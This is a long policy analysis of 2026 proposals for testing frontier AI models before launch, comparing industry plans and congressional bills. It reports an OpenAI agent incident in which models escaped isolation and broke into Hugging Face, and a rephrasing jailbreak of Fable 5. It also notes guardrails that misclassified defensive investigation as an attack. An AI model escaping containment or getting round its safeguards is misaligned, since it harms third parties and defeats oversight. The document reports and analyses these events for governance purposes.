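Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* on July 14, two weeks after the government lifted its controls on Fable 5. He proposes a new body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. The brokerage industry funds FINRA, and AI companies would probably pay for most of the new body, which would need a lot of computing power and highly skilled staff. Independent technical experts would hold a majority on its board, according to the South African news site TechCentral.

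The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as a frontier model. The developer would give the body access to the model up to 30 days before release. The body, federal agencies and the US National Laboratories would then test it for dangerous skills in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs that it deceives people or tries to get around its guardrails. Hassabis suggests updating the tests roughly every quarter at first, because models soon reach top scores on old ones. Developers would help design the early tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret, so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

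Participation would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the US market. Hassabis does not say who would decide that the tests are reliable enough, what counts as a pass, or where a company could appeal. The appeals process could follow FINRA's, under which a broker can appeal a disciplinary decision to the SEC and then to a federal court.

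Hassabis expects companies to join because the frontier label would carry prestige. Prestige may be enough while a test delays a company by 30 days at most, but it probably won't be once a failed test keeps the model off the market.

Within a day, the chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI had endorsed the plan, though xAI's Elon Musk only called it thoughtful and a good starting point. Hassabis described the administration's reaction as very positive in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), and hoped to have the body running before the end of the year. According to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Bloomberg reported three days after Hassabis published that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Bessent had helped develop. In September, however, the administration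 signed a voluntary accord with leading AI companies.

Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, doubts that voluntary schemes work. He argues that international standards bodies in finance succeeded because ignoring them carried real penalties, and that without penalties the outcome is "only a suggestion, not a standard". The later, compulsory stage of Hassabis's plan would meet this objection but would probably need an act of Congress.

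### Amodei's federal agency

Dario Amodei wants the government to be able to block a launch from the start. In his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argues that it made sense to ask companies only for transparency in 2023 and 2024, when nobody knew what form the dangers would take and any required test might have missed them. He thinks the hacking ability of the first Mythos model changed that. He compares frontier models to aeroplanes, which are useful but can kill many people if they are badly designed. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify an aeroplane's design before the aeroplane can carry passengers.

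Under Amodei's plan, a qualified third party would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the tests showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the release or reverse it. The tester could be a federal agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects.

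Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* proposes detailed rules for developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Each developer would have to publish a risk report at least every six months and regularly bring in an independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted report, get access to the company's most capable models, and publish a review stating any disagreement with the company's conclusions.

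Anthropic's proposal is less strict than the comparison with aviation suggests. The FAA checks each new design before it flies, while the proposal's evaluators would examine a developer at intervals, so a dangerous model could come out between two reviews. The developer would have to publish test results with the launch, but they would come from its own tests.

Anthropic offers lawmakers a range of enforcement options. In the most cautious version, the agency could act only if a developer had failed to complete the required reports, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, or if the company or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency's own view of the danger would not be sufficient grounds. It would then have to ask a court for a fine, a ban on further launches or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use.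 In an emergency it might act immediately, but the measure would lapse unless a court upheld it.

In October, Anthropic took a draft bill to members of Congress. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would let the government stop a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk that it would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. Only that department could act, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

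Those thresholds are high enough to exclude a cyberattack that might kill 20 hospital patients and cost $300 million. Under the bill, Lutnick would have had to persuade a judge in June that the jailbreak Amazon found could soon lead to harm on a much larger scale, and Anthropic would have replied that weaker models found the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic lost its models to an export order, and the bill it drafted would make such an order very hard to get. The company has an obvious interest in that, but requiring officials to persuade a judge would also give good protection to any company they dislike.

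### OpenAI's tests without a veto

In June, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed making CAISI a permanent institution and, once it had enough staff and expertise, requiring the most capable models to go through a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI would examine both the model and its safeguards and recommend improvements. The developer would still decide whether to launch, but it would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could launch without penalty.

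The plan relies heavily on embarrassment, since a company could publish an alarming result and launch anyway without breaking any rule. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, raises the more practical problem that the most important requirements depend on test methods and certified assessors that do not exist yet. Lawmakers would have to put these in place before they could enforce anything else. Anthropic's plan has the same weakness, and the company concedes that independent evaluation is still immature.

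OpenAI has since moved towards stronger rules. In September it asked Congress for mandatory requirements, including "pre-deployment evaluation gates", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. In its October proposals, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI again calls for public institutions that can test models before launch. It also asks governments to require companies that build, host or deploy models to secure the systems they control.

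The October proposals draw on an accident at OpenAI. During internal hacking tests with reduced safeguards, its models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. A review tied to public launch would do little to prevent such accidents, because companies have to run these tests before launch.

After the November elections, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called for enforceable safety standards and ways to shut down dangerous systems, according to Jolyen's *OpenAI Executive Proposes AI Policy Agenda Ahead of 2028 U.S. Election* (2026). Then, on November 30, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The company did not say who would enforce this requirement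 or what role governments would play (InfoCom, *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη*, 2026).

OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next words of a text. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and do not reflect the gains a model makes by reasoning in steps. Perplexity also does not show which skills a model has, so a reviewer would still need separate tests for dangerous ones, such as hacking.

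### The designs side by side

| Design | Who tests | What triggers a test | Who can block a release | Who pays | Who hears appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, July 2026 | A standards body, with federal agencies and the National Laboratories | Benchmark scores above set thresholds | Nobody at first; later, a model must pass to enter the US market | Mostly the industry | Not specified |
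| Amodei and Anthropic, June 2026 | A federal agency, or evaluators the government authorises | Computing power used in training, plus the developer's revenue or research spending | A federal agency, possibly only through a court | Undecided; options include an industry fund and public money | The courts, on a fast track |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | Private evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Periodic review of large developers | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Developers may pay, but not according to the result | A court makes the decision in the first place |
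| OpenAI, June 2026 | CAISI | Public release of one of the most capable models | Nobody | Public money for CAISI | None, because CAISI only gives advice |

None of these designs uses the companies' jailbreak scales to decide when to act. A scale would fit most easily into Hassabis's plan, which has developers work with the standards body on critical vulnerabilities found after release. The body would need a way to decide which vulnerabilities are critical, and it could use the Frontier Model Forum's draft scale.

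### Official hazard levels

Somebody has to decide how much protection a given AI ability requires, whoever runs the tests. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) would have government agencies set official hazard levels, each with required safeguards, like the levels for nuclear sites and biological laboratories. People may handle harmless bacteria on an open bench, but research on the Ebola virus requires a sealed laboratory and, usually, full-body suits with their own air supply, and the scientists doing it cannot choose weaker safeguards.

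Anthropic loosely based its original AI Safety Levels on the US government's biosafety levels, as METR noted in an earlier study of company policies. But Anthropic wrote its levels itself and could change them, as it did in February 2026. Official levels would apply to every developer, so officials could have used them in June to compare GPT-5.6 with Mythos.

Other dangerous industries provide precedents. The research organisation RAND studied how the nuclear, chemical and health care industries enforce common security standards. The bodies that set up those systems believed that market forces alone would not produce adequate safeguards, so they used rewards and penalties to make safeguards worthwhile for companies.

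But models are harder to classify than viruses. Ebola is about equally dangerous from year to year, and microbiologists broadly agree on what it does. A model's danger depends on which tools the testers give it and on what attackers can already get elsewhere. Agencies would therefore have to choose between a fixed and a moving baseline, as companies do now. Nearly every new model might soon be rated at the top level if the baseline were fixed, while agencies would have to keep reclassifying old models if it moved.

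Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) suggests a milder version that would let companies keep writing their own safety frameworks but hold them to federal minimum standards, with independent checks. It would also let the government see models that companies use only internally, which would help with accidents like the one at OpenAI.

### What existing law requires

ARI complains in *The path for federal frontier AI governance* that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, for example, makes large developers publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but leaves them to design the safeguards. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend the California law as a way to gather evidence before lawmakers commit to stricter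 rules that may be wrong. They still want California to build up independent evaluation and to make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

The European Union also relies mainly on frameworks and reports. Its AI Act places extra duties on the developers of the most advanced models, and the Safety and Security Chapter of its code of practice describes one way to fulfil them, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties in the Act are binding.

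China comes closest to a general check before launch because it requires companies to register AI services before offering them to the public. It also has something like official hazard levels. A framework from its cybersecurity standards committee sorts AI risks into five tiers and puts tools for designing pathogens in the "major" or "especially major" tier, according to *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026).

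### The bills in Congress

Congress has not passed a comparable federal law, though there are several competing proposals. According to DLA Piper's *US Federal*, *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a House discussion draft from June, would make large developers publish frameworks and would have CAISI license private "independent verification organizations" to check on them. The draft considers protection acceptable if it ensures that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. By that definition, a model expected to bring great medical advances could carry a larger risk of disaster than one that only wrote advertisements. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls the draft the best federal framework up to that point but thinks it would do more harm than good as written, because it would override so many state AI laws.

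The House's FRONTIER Act followed in July. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that OpenAI supports the bill, which would require independent audits. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts any loss of control over a frontier model as a critical safety incident, while Anthropic's June framework would count one only if it caused death or injury. A model that broke out of its test environment and hurt nobody would probably count under the bill, but might not under Anthropic's framework. The analysis *Congress moves at tech pace* finds that the bill would let the government see a great deal but act only on large events.

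Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, calls Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws. In June, Anthropic had said Congress should override state laws only if the federal rules were at least as strong as the strongest measures in its framework.

Other proposals would make review a condition of release. A 2025 bill would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department and ban the deployment of any covered model, open-source or not, unless its developer took part. The penalty for violations would be at least $1 million a day, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell proposed having NIST write safety standards and requiring independent audits before developers release covered models, as MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases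 Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reported.

The Senate left for its pre-election recess without advancing a comprehensive package. Democrats then won both chambers in November, and Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, could become its chair again in January. Any bill that has not passed by then will have to be reintroduced in the new Congress. Cantwell's return as chair would improve the chances of mandatory audits, but President Trump could veto a bill that required them.

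### Rules that smaller rivals cannot afford

Critics of these plans point out that the companies facing regulation are drafting it. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry gains control of its own regulator, and large companies can use that control to write rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. For example, a 30-day review would use up a third of the remaining time for a startup with one model and enough money for three months, but it would barely affect Google.

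Hassabis's plan is especially open to this objection, because the largest companies would pay for most of the standards body and help write its first tests. State laws also give some reason for suspicion. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state bills failed, while more modest ones that copied what the industry already did became law. That could reflect industry influence, though lawmakers may also prefer rules that somebody has already tried. In 2024, OpenAI opposed a California bill that would have required risk assessments and a way to shut models down. Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, cites that record in questioning the company's new support for strong standards.

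The companies' main answer is to exempt small developers. Anthropic would do this by size and Hassabis by capability. A company with 40 employees might spend $200 million a year on research and train a model as good at hacking as Mythos. Anthropic's thresholds would exempt the company, which would save it money but leave a very dangerous model with no required outside review. Hassabis's benchmarks would cover the model, but the company would face the same review as Google. Hassabis's rule seems better for a body meant to prevent catastrophes, as long as the review costs small developers little or nothing.

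An evaluator that depends on fees from the companies it examines also has a reason to be lenient, even if no single payment depends on the result, because a company can hire a different evaluator the next year. Anthropic warned about such "evaluator shopping" in its framework and suggested that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. The reported terms of its October bill, which lets companies pay evaluators directly, include no such assignment. The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office, which investigates spending and programmes for Congress, report every year on whether auditors remain independent of AI companies.

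The policy paper *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) suggests further protections, such as requiring staff to wait before moving between the regulator and the industry, and having the regulator employ its own technical experts. Publicly funding the whole system would be simpler, but Congress would have to provide far more than the $10 million a year that CAISI has now.

### Developers outside the United States

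A US body could test American models thoroughly and still miss a dangerous one from abroad. Hassabis says his rules could apply to frontier models from any country, but TechCentral points out that he does not explain how the body would make Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Zhipu AI submit their models. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, argues that security comes from broad access to AI, and he has released the company's latest model as open source.

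The United States has some leverage over foreign companies that want American customers. In the later stage of Hassabis's plan, a model that failed its tests could not be deployed in the US market. OpenAI's proposal would also bar federal agencies from using frontier models that had not been through a recognised safety evaluation. Both measures could work well against a company that sells cloud access to its model, because it would lose paying customers.

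The American rules would be much less effective against a developer that releases its model's weights for anyone to download. The government could forbid American cloud companies from hosting an unreviewed model, which would keep it out of most ordinary businesses, but a criminal could still run a private copy. Only the developer or the government of the country where it operates can stop such a model before release. Hassabis hopes the American rules will grow into an international agreement. Cantwell wants common standards with allies and a secure line to Beijing for serious AI incidents, like the Cold War hotline to Moscow.

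Other governments may not want to join a system that the US government runs. TechCentral objects that Hassabis gives African countries no voice in a body that would help decide which models reach their markets. The Fable 5 shutdown cut off users everywhere, and foreign governments will probably want some say over the next shutdown before they accept American tests as their own.

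## The case against government review of launches

The dispute is over whether the launch of a frontier model should have to wait for the results of tests by government scientists. Hardly anyone in this debate objects to the tests themselves.

Some critics reject any approval requirement, however well designed. Castro (2026), in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, wants Congress to give CAISI more money for voluntary testing but no power to delay a release. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, argues that mandatory vetting would do little for security and greatly harm competition. Both wrote in May, when the White House was considering an order modelled on how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves new drugs.

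Other critics could accept review if a law set its limits. Londoño (2026) argues in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, that FDA-style approval is undesirable but that the improvised system of June is even worse, because the FDA at least has to decide on technical grounds. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, supports reviewable oversight but objects that nobody had written any rules for switching a model off.

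The administration has changed its position repeatedly. Its 2025 AI Action Plan called AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". In May 2026 its chief economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, said it was studying an order requiring models to be "proven safe" before release. The order Trump signed on June 2 disclaimed any licensing requirement, but ten days later the Commerce Department forced Fable 5 offline. Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior AI adviser until the end of June, still told the Financial Times that "there will not be an FDA for AI", as TechCentral reported. Perhaps officials dislike standing rules but want to be free to act in an emergency. That would be consistent, but it would give them wide powers with few rules, which is what Londoño and Krikorian fear.

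### A voluntary review that nobody can refuse

Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, made the best-known version of this argument on June 26, the day OpenAI began its restricted preview. In *What Should Be Done*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he wrote that the executive order had created "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". His main complaint was that nobody knew how to get the licence, including the officials who grant it. An official with no standard to apply will always find it safest to say no. Ball also doubted that the administration could write a good standard soon, since it had fired a new head of CAISI within days of hiring him. Ball disclosed that he was about to join OpenAI, which had an interest in the matter.

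Ball's forecast was too pessimistic, since officials let Fable 5 return five days later and GPT-5.6 launch on July 9, both before they had finished their framework. His claim in Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* that a company needs "an explicit green light" was more accurate, because OpenAI waited until it got one. Fortune (2026) also concluded that the United States was running what amounted to a licensing regime while denying it.

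Some supporters of review accept all of this but conclude the opposite. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues that because a government veto is "already the status quo", Congress should make review mandatory, with time limits and as much openness as practicable. Just Security describes the June order as groundwork for such a system because it creates a government test of when a model has become dangerous.

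Ball would rather have the government license private auditors, perhaps one for cyber risks, another for biology and a third for AI systems that help build their successors. The auditors would check whether a company follows its own safety framework. Certification could be compulsory, or the government could reward it with protection from lawsuits or with federal contracts. Even if certification were voluntary, Ball expects that large businesses and insurers would avoid a company without it. He does not object to voluntary schemes becoming compulsory in practice, as long as companies can find out the requirements. The Cato Institute does object, and worries that "voluntary" standards backed by procurement rules and liability would push developers to suppress lawful speech.

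The auditors would examine the company rather than each model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) had already defended this approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. A company produces many models, and before long a model's weights might change every day. In an article posted by the advocacy group Encode, Helen Toner of Georgetown University points out that launch reviews also miss risky internal use, and that a barrier to release would lengthen the time when only the developer can study a model. Besides the familiar worry about auditors paid by the companies they audit, Sexton objects that the bills now in Congress don't require anyone to decide before a launch whether to block it.

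A single company that refused review, launched a covered model anyway and suffered no retaliation would be good evidence for the White House's claim that the review is voluntary. But the administration does not say which models it has reviewed, so outsiders cannot look for such a case.

### Leverage over companies

A government that can delay a company's main product can ask for other things in return for approval. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that an administration could "extract concessions" from AI companies, at first for good purposes and later to restrict speech. The left-leaning Center for American Progress imagines officials secretly demanding political content as a condition of release, or a president holding back one company's model while approving one from a rival in which his family has invested.

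Castro wrote in May that the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic would have looked very different if the government could easily have delayed the company's commercial launches. A month later, the government took two of Anthropic's models off the market. The R Street Institute, another free-market group, notes that Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models. It calls the June order "a standing policy tool" for use against any company that becomes inconvenient.

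The evidence that officials singled out Anthropic is mixed. GPT-5.5 found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests and stayed on sale. According to Krikorian, it was also nearly as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, the first Mythos model, completing the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack in two of ten attempts, compared with three for Mythos Preview. But Mythos 5 was newer than Mythos Preview. The government also had no comparable feud with OpenAI, yet only two weeks later it asked the company to hold back GPT-5.6, though it did not order it to, as it had with Anthropic.

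Supporters of a review law can answer that this leverage comes from other legal powers, not from review. Londoño himself says the administration needs only some legal tool, such as export controls or a supply chain designation, and it would have both even if it had never tested a model. A good law might reduce that leverage. Ball points out that the FDA can reject a drug only for reasons listed in a statute, must explain its decision in writing, and may have to defend it in court. Sexton concedes that giving the executive branch authority over releases would still invite interference. The argument is therefore much stronger against official discretion than against review under a law.

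Opponents also object on free speech grounds. Castro compares models to publications, which Americans may print without government permission. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, though they would still classify limits on releasing a model as an administrative prior restraint. Courts have sometimes allowed such restraints when the decision is quick and a judge can review it, which is another reason for launch reviews to have deadlines and appeals.

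Whether officials favour some companies over others is partly a question of fact. Someone could compare how officials respond to equally serious flaws in different companies' models, provided the companies rated those flaws on a common scale and reported them.

### What defenders lose

Katie Moussouris argues that the June order harmed the people it was supposed to protect. Amazon's researchers first asked Fable 5 to review code for security issues, and it refused. They then asked it to "fix this code", and it did. Kahn (2026) reports that Moussouris found the bypass easy but thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk. A model has to find a bug before it can fix it, so a filter that reliably stopped it from finding bugs would also stop it from fixing them.

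Moussouris has seen a similar mistake before. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement between governments on export controls, restricted "intrusion software" in terms so broad that they also covered reporting vulnerabilities and responding to attacks. She helped negotiate exemptions for defensive work, which took years. She also recalls, in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, that the US government treated strong encryption as a munition in the 1990s, so browsers shipped with weak encryption that attackers could break. She now expects every American developer to adopt oversensitive filters for fear of being next, though she would keep some guardrails.

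The best numbers on what defenders gain come from Mozilla. In a single release, its Firefox team fixed 271 bugs that Mythos Preview had found. By late May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to the maintainers of 281 open-source projects.

But the maintainers had patched only 97 of the 1,596 bugs, about 6%. Krikorian takes this to mean that there are too few people to sort and repair bugs. If so, two more weeks of public access to Fable 5 would probably have added to the backlog of unpatched bugs. Mozilla also made its repairs during a restricted preview, which suggests that defenders can get much of the benefit before a public launch.

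That is roughly the government's position. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an official told Axios in June that Fable 5 had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which could happen within weeks. Sexton would also give defenders of critical infrastructure access first. Moussouris answers that most organisations will never qualify for a model like Mythos, and that those left out are often the ones that most need help.

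Staged release works only if the early partners repair software that everyone else uses. Mozilla does, since anyone can install the new Firefox, but a bank that fixes its own payment system helps only its own customers. The government could settle much of this argument by counting how many flaws the early partners find in shared software and how many of those flaws are patched by the public launch.

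### Safeguards that skilled attackers get past

The security expert Bruce Schneier thinks the fuss over Fable 5 misses the point. He calls the model "another incremental improvement", according to Berkman Klein Center's *The Anthropic ‘Fable’ saga proves* (2026). He assumes that other frontier models are at most a few months behind and open-source models less than a year. He also assumes that better software around a weaker model can already close some of the gap. Lawfare notes that the Chinese company Z.ai released its open model GLM-5.2 the day after the June order and advertised it as free of borders.

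If Schneier is right, a reviewer who rejects a model over a flaw in its safeguards mostly stops people who would have achieved little anyway. A teenager may give up after a few refusals, but a foreign intelligence service, the threat Lutnick named, can use another model or pay experts to find a jailbreak. Lyons adds that even developers with full access to a model cannot predict everything it will do, so a government certificate would give "a false sense of security".

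Krikorian agrees that "friction is not safety", but he also admits that friction and time have some value. Many criminals are opportunists, and a jailbreak that takes a lot of time and effort will deter far more of them than an easy one.

The same argument can also support stricter review. If safeguards do not stop skilled attackers, a reviewer should assume that a public launch gives those attackers everything the model can do. Officials gave a similar reason for holding back GPT-5.6. Opponents of review who make this argument therefore have to rely on Schneier's other claim, that attackers will soon get the same abilities elsewhere.

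Testers can measure how soon open-weight models catch up with closed ones by running the same simulated attacks on every important open-weight model when it comes out. Keeping a dangerous model off the market gives hospitals most of a year to patch their systems if open models catch up in nine months, but almost no time if they catch up in three weeks. Company claims are a poor substitute for these tests. Moonshot says its open-weight Kimi K3 beats Fable 5 at rebuilding software projects from scratch but trails the best closed models overall, and we can infer little from that about whether it can break into a power company.

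### The case for open weights

Advocates of open-weight models go further and argue that wide access makes everyone safer. On July 24 a group of technology companies published a letter against "premature restrictions" on such models. They warned that restrictions would drive users to Chinese systems, as Chow (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*. By August 3 more than 270 organisations had signed the letter, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits*.

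The letter accepts that open models carry "real and distinct risks", but says that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. An incident this year supports the second point. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, its staff tried to investigate with closed models, but the guardrails on Claude Opus and Fable misclassified the work as an attack. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

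Krikorian argues that openness has always favoured defenders because there are more of them and they coordinate better. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* adds the political argument that open models make it harder for any government to control access to information.

Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University, told CBS News that safeguards on an open-weight model are "effectively meaningless", since users can remove them. The comparison with open-source software also has a weakness. Someone who finds a bug in an open-source program can often fix it for everyone. But when an open-weight model finds a bug in a hospital's equipment, the manufacturer has to write a patch and the hospital has to install it, and an attacker can exploit the bug without waiting for either.

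Many of the signatories have something to gain. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model, and Microsoft rents out computers for the same purpose. Truthout's *Big Tech's Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* casts equal suspicion on a rival letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, in which more than 1,300 people asked the US government to support an international effort to slow frontier development. It argues that the slowdown could make the leading AI companies indispensable to writing the rules.

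The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a compromise in which developers could cooperate on security without breaking antitrust law. In exchange, they would release open-weight versions of their models on a regular schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. This seems a modest concession for critics of licensing to make.

Better records would also help here. Investigators of real break-ins could note which model the attackers used, if they can tell, and security teams could note which model they used for repairs.

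### Punishing the harm instead

The remaining argument is that the government should prosecute the people who do the damage. flyingpenguin's *Fable Export Control Is Bully Economics*, a post on a security blog, describes the usual American doctrine as prosecuting "the use and the user" and leaving the tool alone. The June executive order partly takes this approach. It directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026).

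Lyons would also rely on lawsuits to establish which design choices had caused injuries, and industry standards could develop from the results. Castro would put the effort into repairing old and unpatched systems, because attackers already exploit them without AI.

Companies sometimes withhold models without a government order. Anthropic kept the first Mythos model from the public, and OpenAI announced in late September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, according to Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. That week, six companies signed an accord with Trump that endorsed internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. Townhall's *President Trump Just Secured a Major AI Safety Accord* (2026) predicts that the market will enforce these promises through lawsuits, lost customers and nervous investors.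 Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, is more guarded but calls the accord "in many ways a positive step".

In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated binding security agreements with companies criticizes the accord for saying what each company "should" do, where a government lawyer would insist on "will" or "shall". Just Security accuses the industry of telling lawmakers that existing law is enough and then telling courts that it does not cover AI.

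Liability has other limits when the harm is very large. A company cannot pay for damage that exceeds its assets, and American prosecutors can rarely arrest a hacker who works for a foreign government. A developer can also blame whoever jailbroke its model.

OpenAI cannot use that last defence in the Hugging Face case, because its own agents carried out the attack. On the day of the accord, a legal nonprofit in California sued the company over the attack. If OpenAI escapes liability even in this case, lawsuits can hardly replace review. If it loses, Lyons's argument is stronger, though a court would still find it harder to hold a developer responsible for what a stranger did with a jailbreak.

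## Would different raters give the same finding the same score?

Most proposals for handling dangerous launches need somebody to tell a serious flaw from a trivial one. A shared scale helps only if people who distrust each other would give the same flaw roughly the same score. The jailbreak scales are too new for anyone to know whether raters would agree. But people have used CVSS, the scale for ordinary software flaws, for two decades, and researchers have tested how well its users agree.

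### How often CVSS raters disagree

For *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues ran an online survey of 196 people who use CVSS at work. Each participant scored four software flaws from short descriptions. They looked closely at three of the questions behind a score: where an attacker has to be to reach the flaw, whether the attack needs a victim to do something, and whether the damage spreads beyond the flawed component, which CVSS calls "scope".

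One flaw let an attacker store malicious code in a web page, where it ran for everyone who opened the page. Officially, this attack needs a victim to do something, because somebody has to visit the page. 58% of the raters gave this answer, but many others thought a visit didn't count. Agreement was 0.02 on a scale where 0 means no agreement beyond chance and 1 means complete agreement. It was little better on scope, where one participant wrote that asking ten people gets you "10 coin tosses". Raters split about 60 to 40 on scope for all five flaws examined.

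Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of the same flaws again. Although the descriptions had not changed, 68% of them put at least one flaw in a different severity band. Of the 118 repeat ratings, 51 (43%) changed.

Years of experience with CVSS made no difference. People who consulted the official documents while rating did better, but about 30% of participants had never read them, and the guidance on hard cases was scattered across three documents. This is mildly encouraging for the jailbreak scales, because their drafters could put clear examples in one place. More worryingly, one participant worked backwards, picking an arbitrary answer because it produced the low score that felt right. A biased rater could do the same on the jailbreak scales.

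These figures probably overstate how much raters disagree about ordinary flaws, because Wunder and colleagues chose questions and flaws that experts had called contentious. They also describe an earlier study in which Holm and Afridi chose most of the flaws at random. In that study, 38% of ratings still fell in a different severity band from the one in the US government's vulnerability database.

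In other ways, the 2023 survey was an easy test. Wunder and colleagues did not examine agreement on how much damage a flaw could do, because that depends too heavily on knowing the affected system. Capability gain, the most important part of both jailbreak scales, requires even more outside knowledge, because a rater has to know what every other available tool can do. The participants also had no stake in the result, unlike Anthropic and the Commerce Department in June 2026.

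### Scores, forecasts and decisions

Even if raters agreed on every score, the scores could still lead people to fix the wrong flaws first, because CVSS severity has been a poor guide to which flaws attackers will use. Security specialists have developed two other methods to compensate for this.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days. It draws on more than 1,400 variables, including data from companies that observe attacks. Resilient Cyber reports that an organisation using EPSS can cover the same risk with an eighth of the repair work that a CVSS-based strategy needs. Anyone can check the forecasts after 30 days. A similar forecast for jailbreaks would need a record of which ones attackers had used, and developers do not yet pool such records in public.

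The other method is Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency adopted in place of its CVSS-based repair deadlines. SSVC is a decision tree. An analyst answers a few questions, such as whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw, whether the affected system is exposed to the internet, and whether an attack could run automatically. The answers lead to an action, such as repairing the flaw immediately or waiting for the next scheduled update. Two hospitals can properly reach different decisions about the same flaw if only one has the affected server connected to the internet.

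Disagreement between raters is easier to deal with in a decision tree like SSVC's than in a points total. Two analysts who answer a question differently may still reach the same action, and if they don't, they can see which question they disagreed on. When raters add up points, every disagreement changes the total, and the total doesn't show which answers differed. SSVC still needs good data, and Resilient Cyber warns that the data on many software flaws is incomplete.

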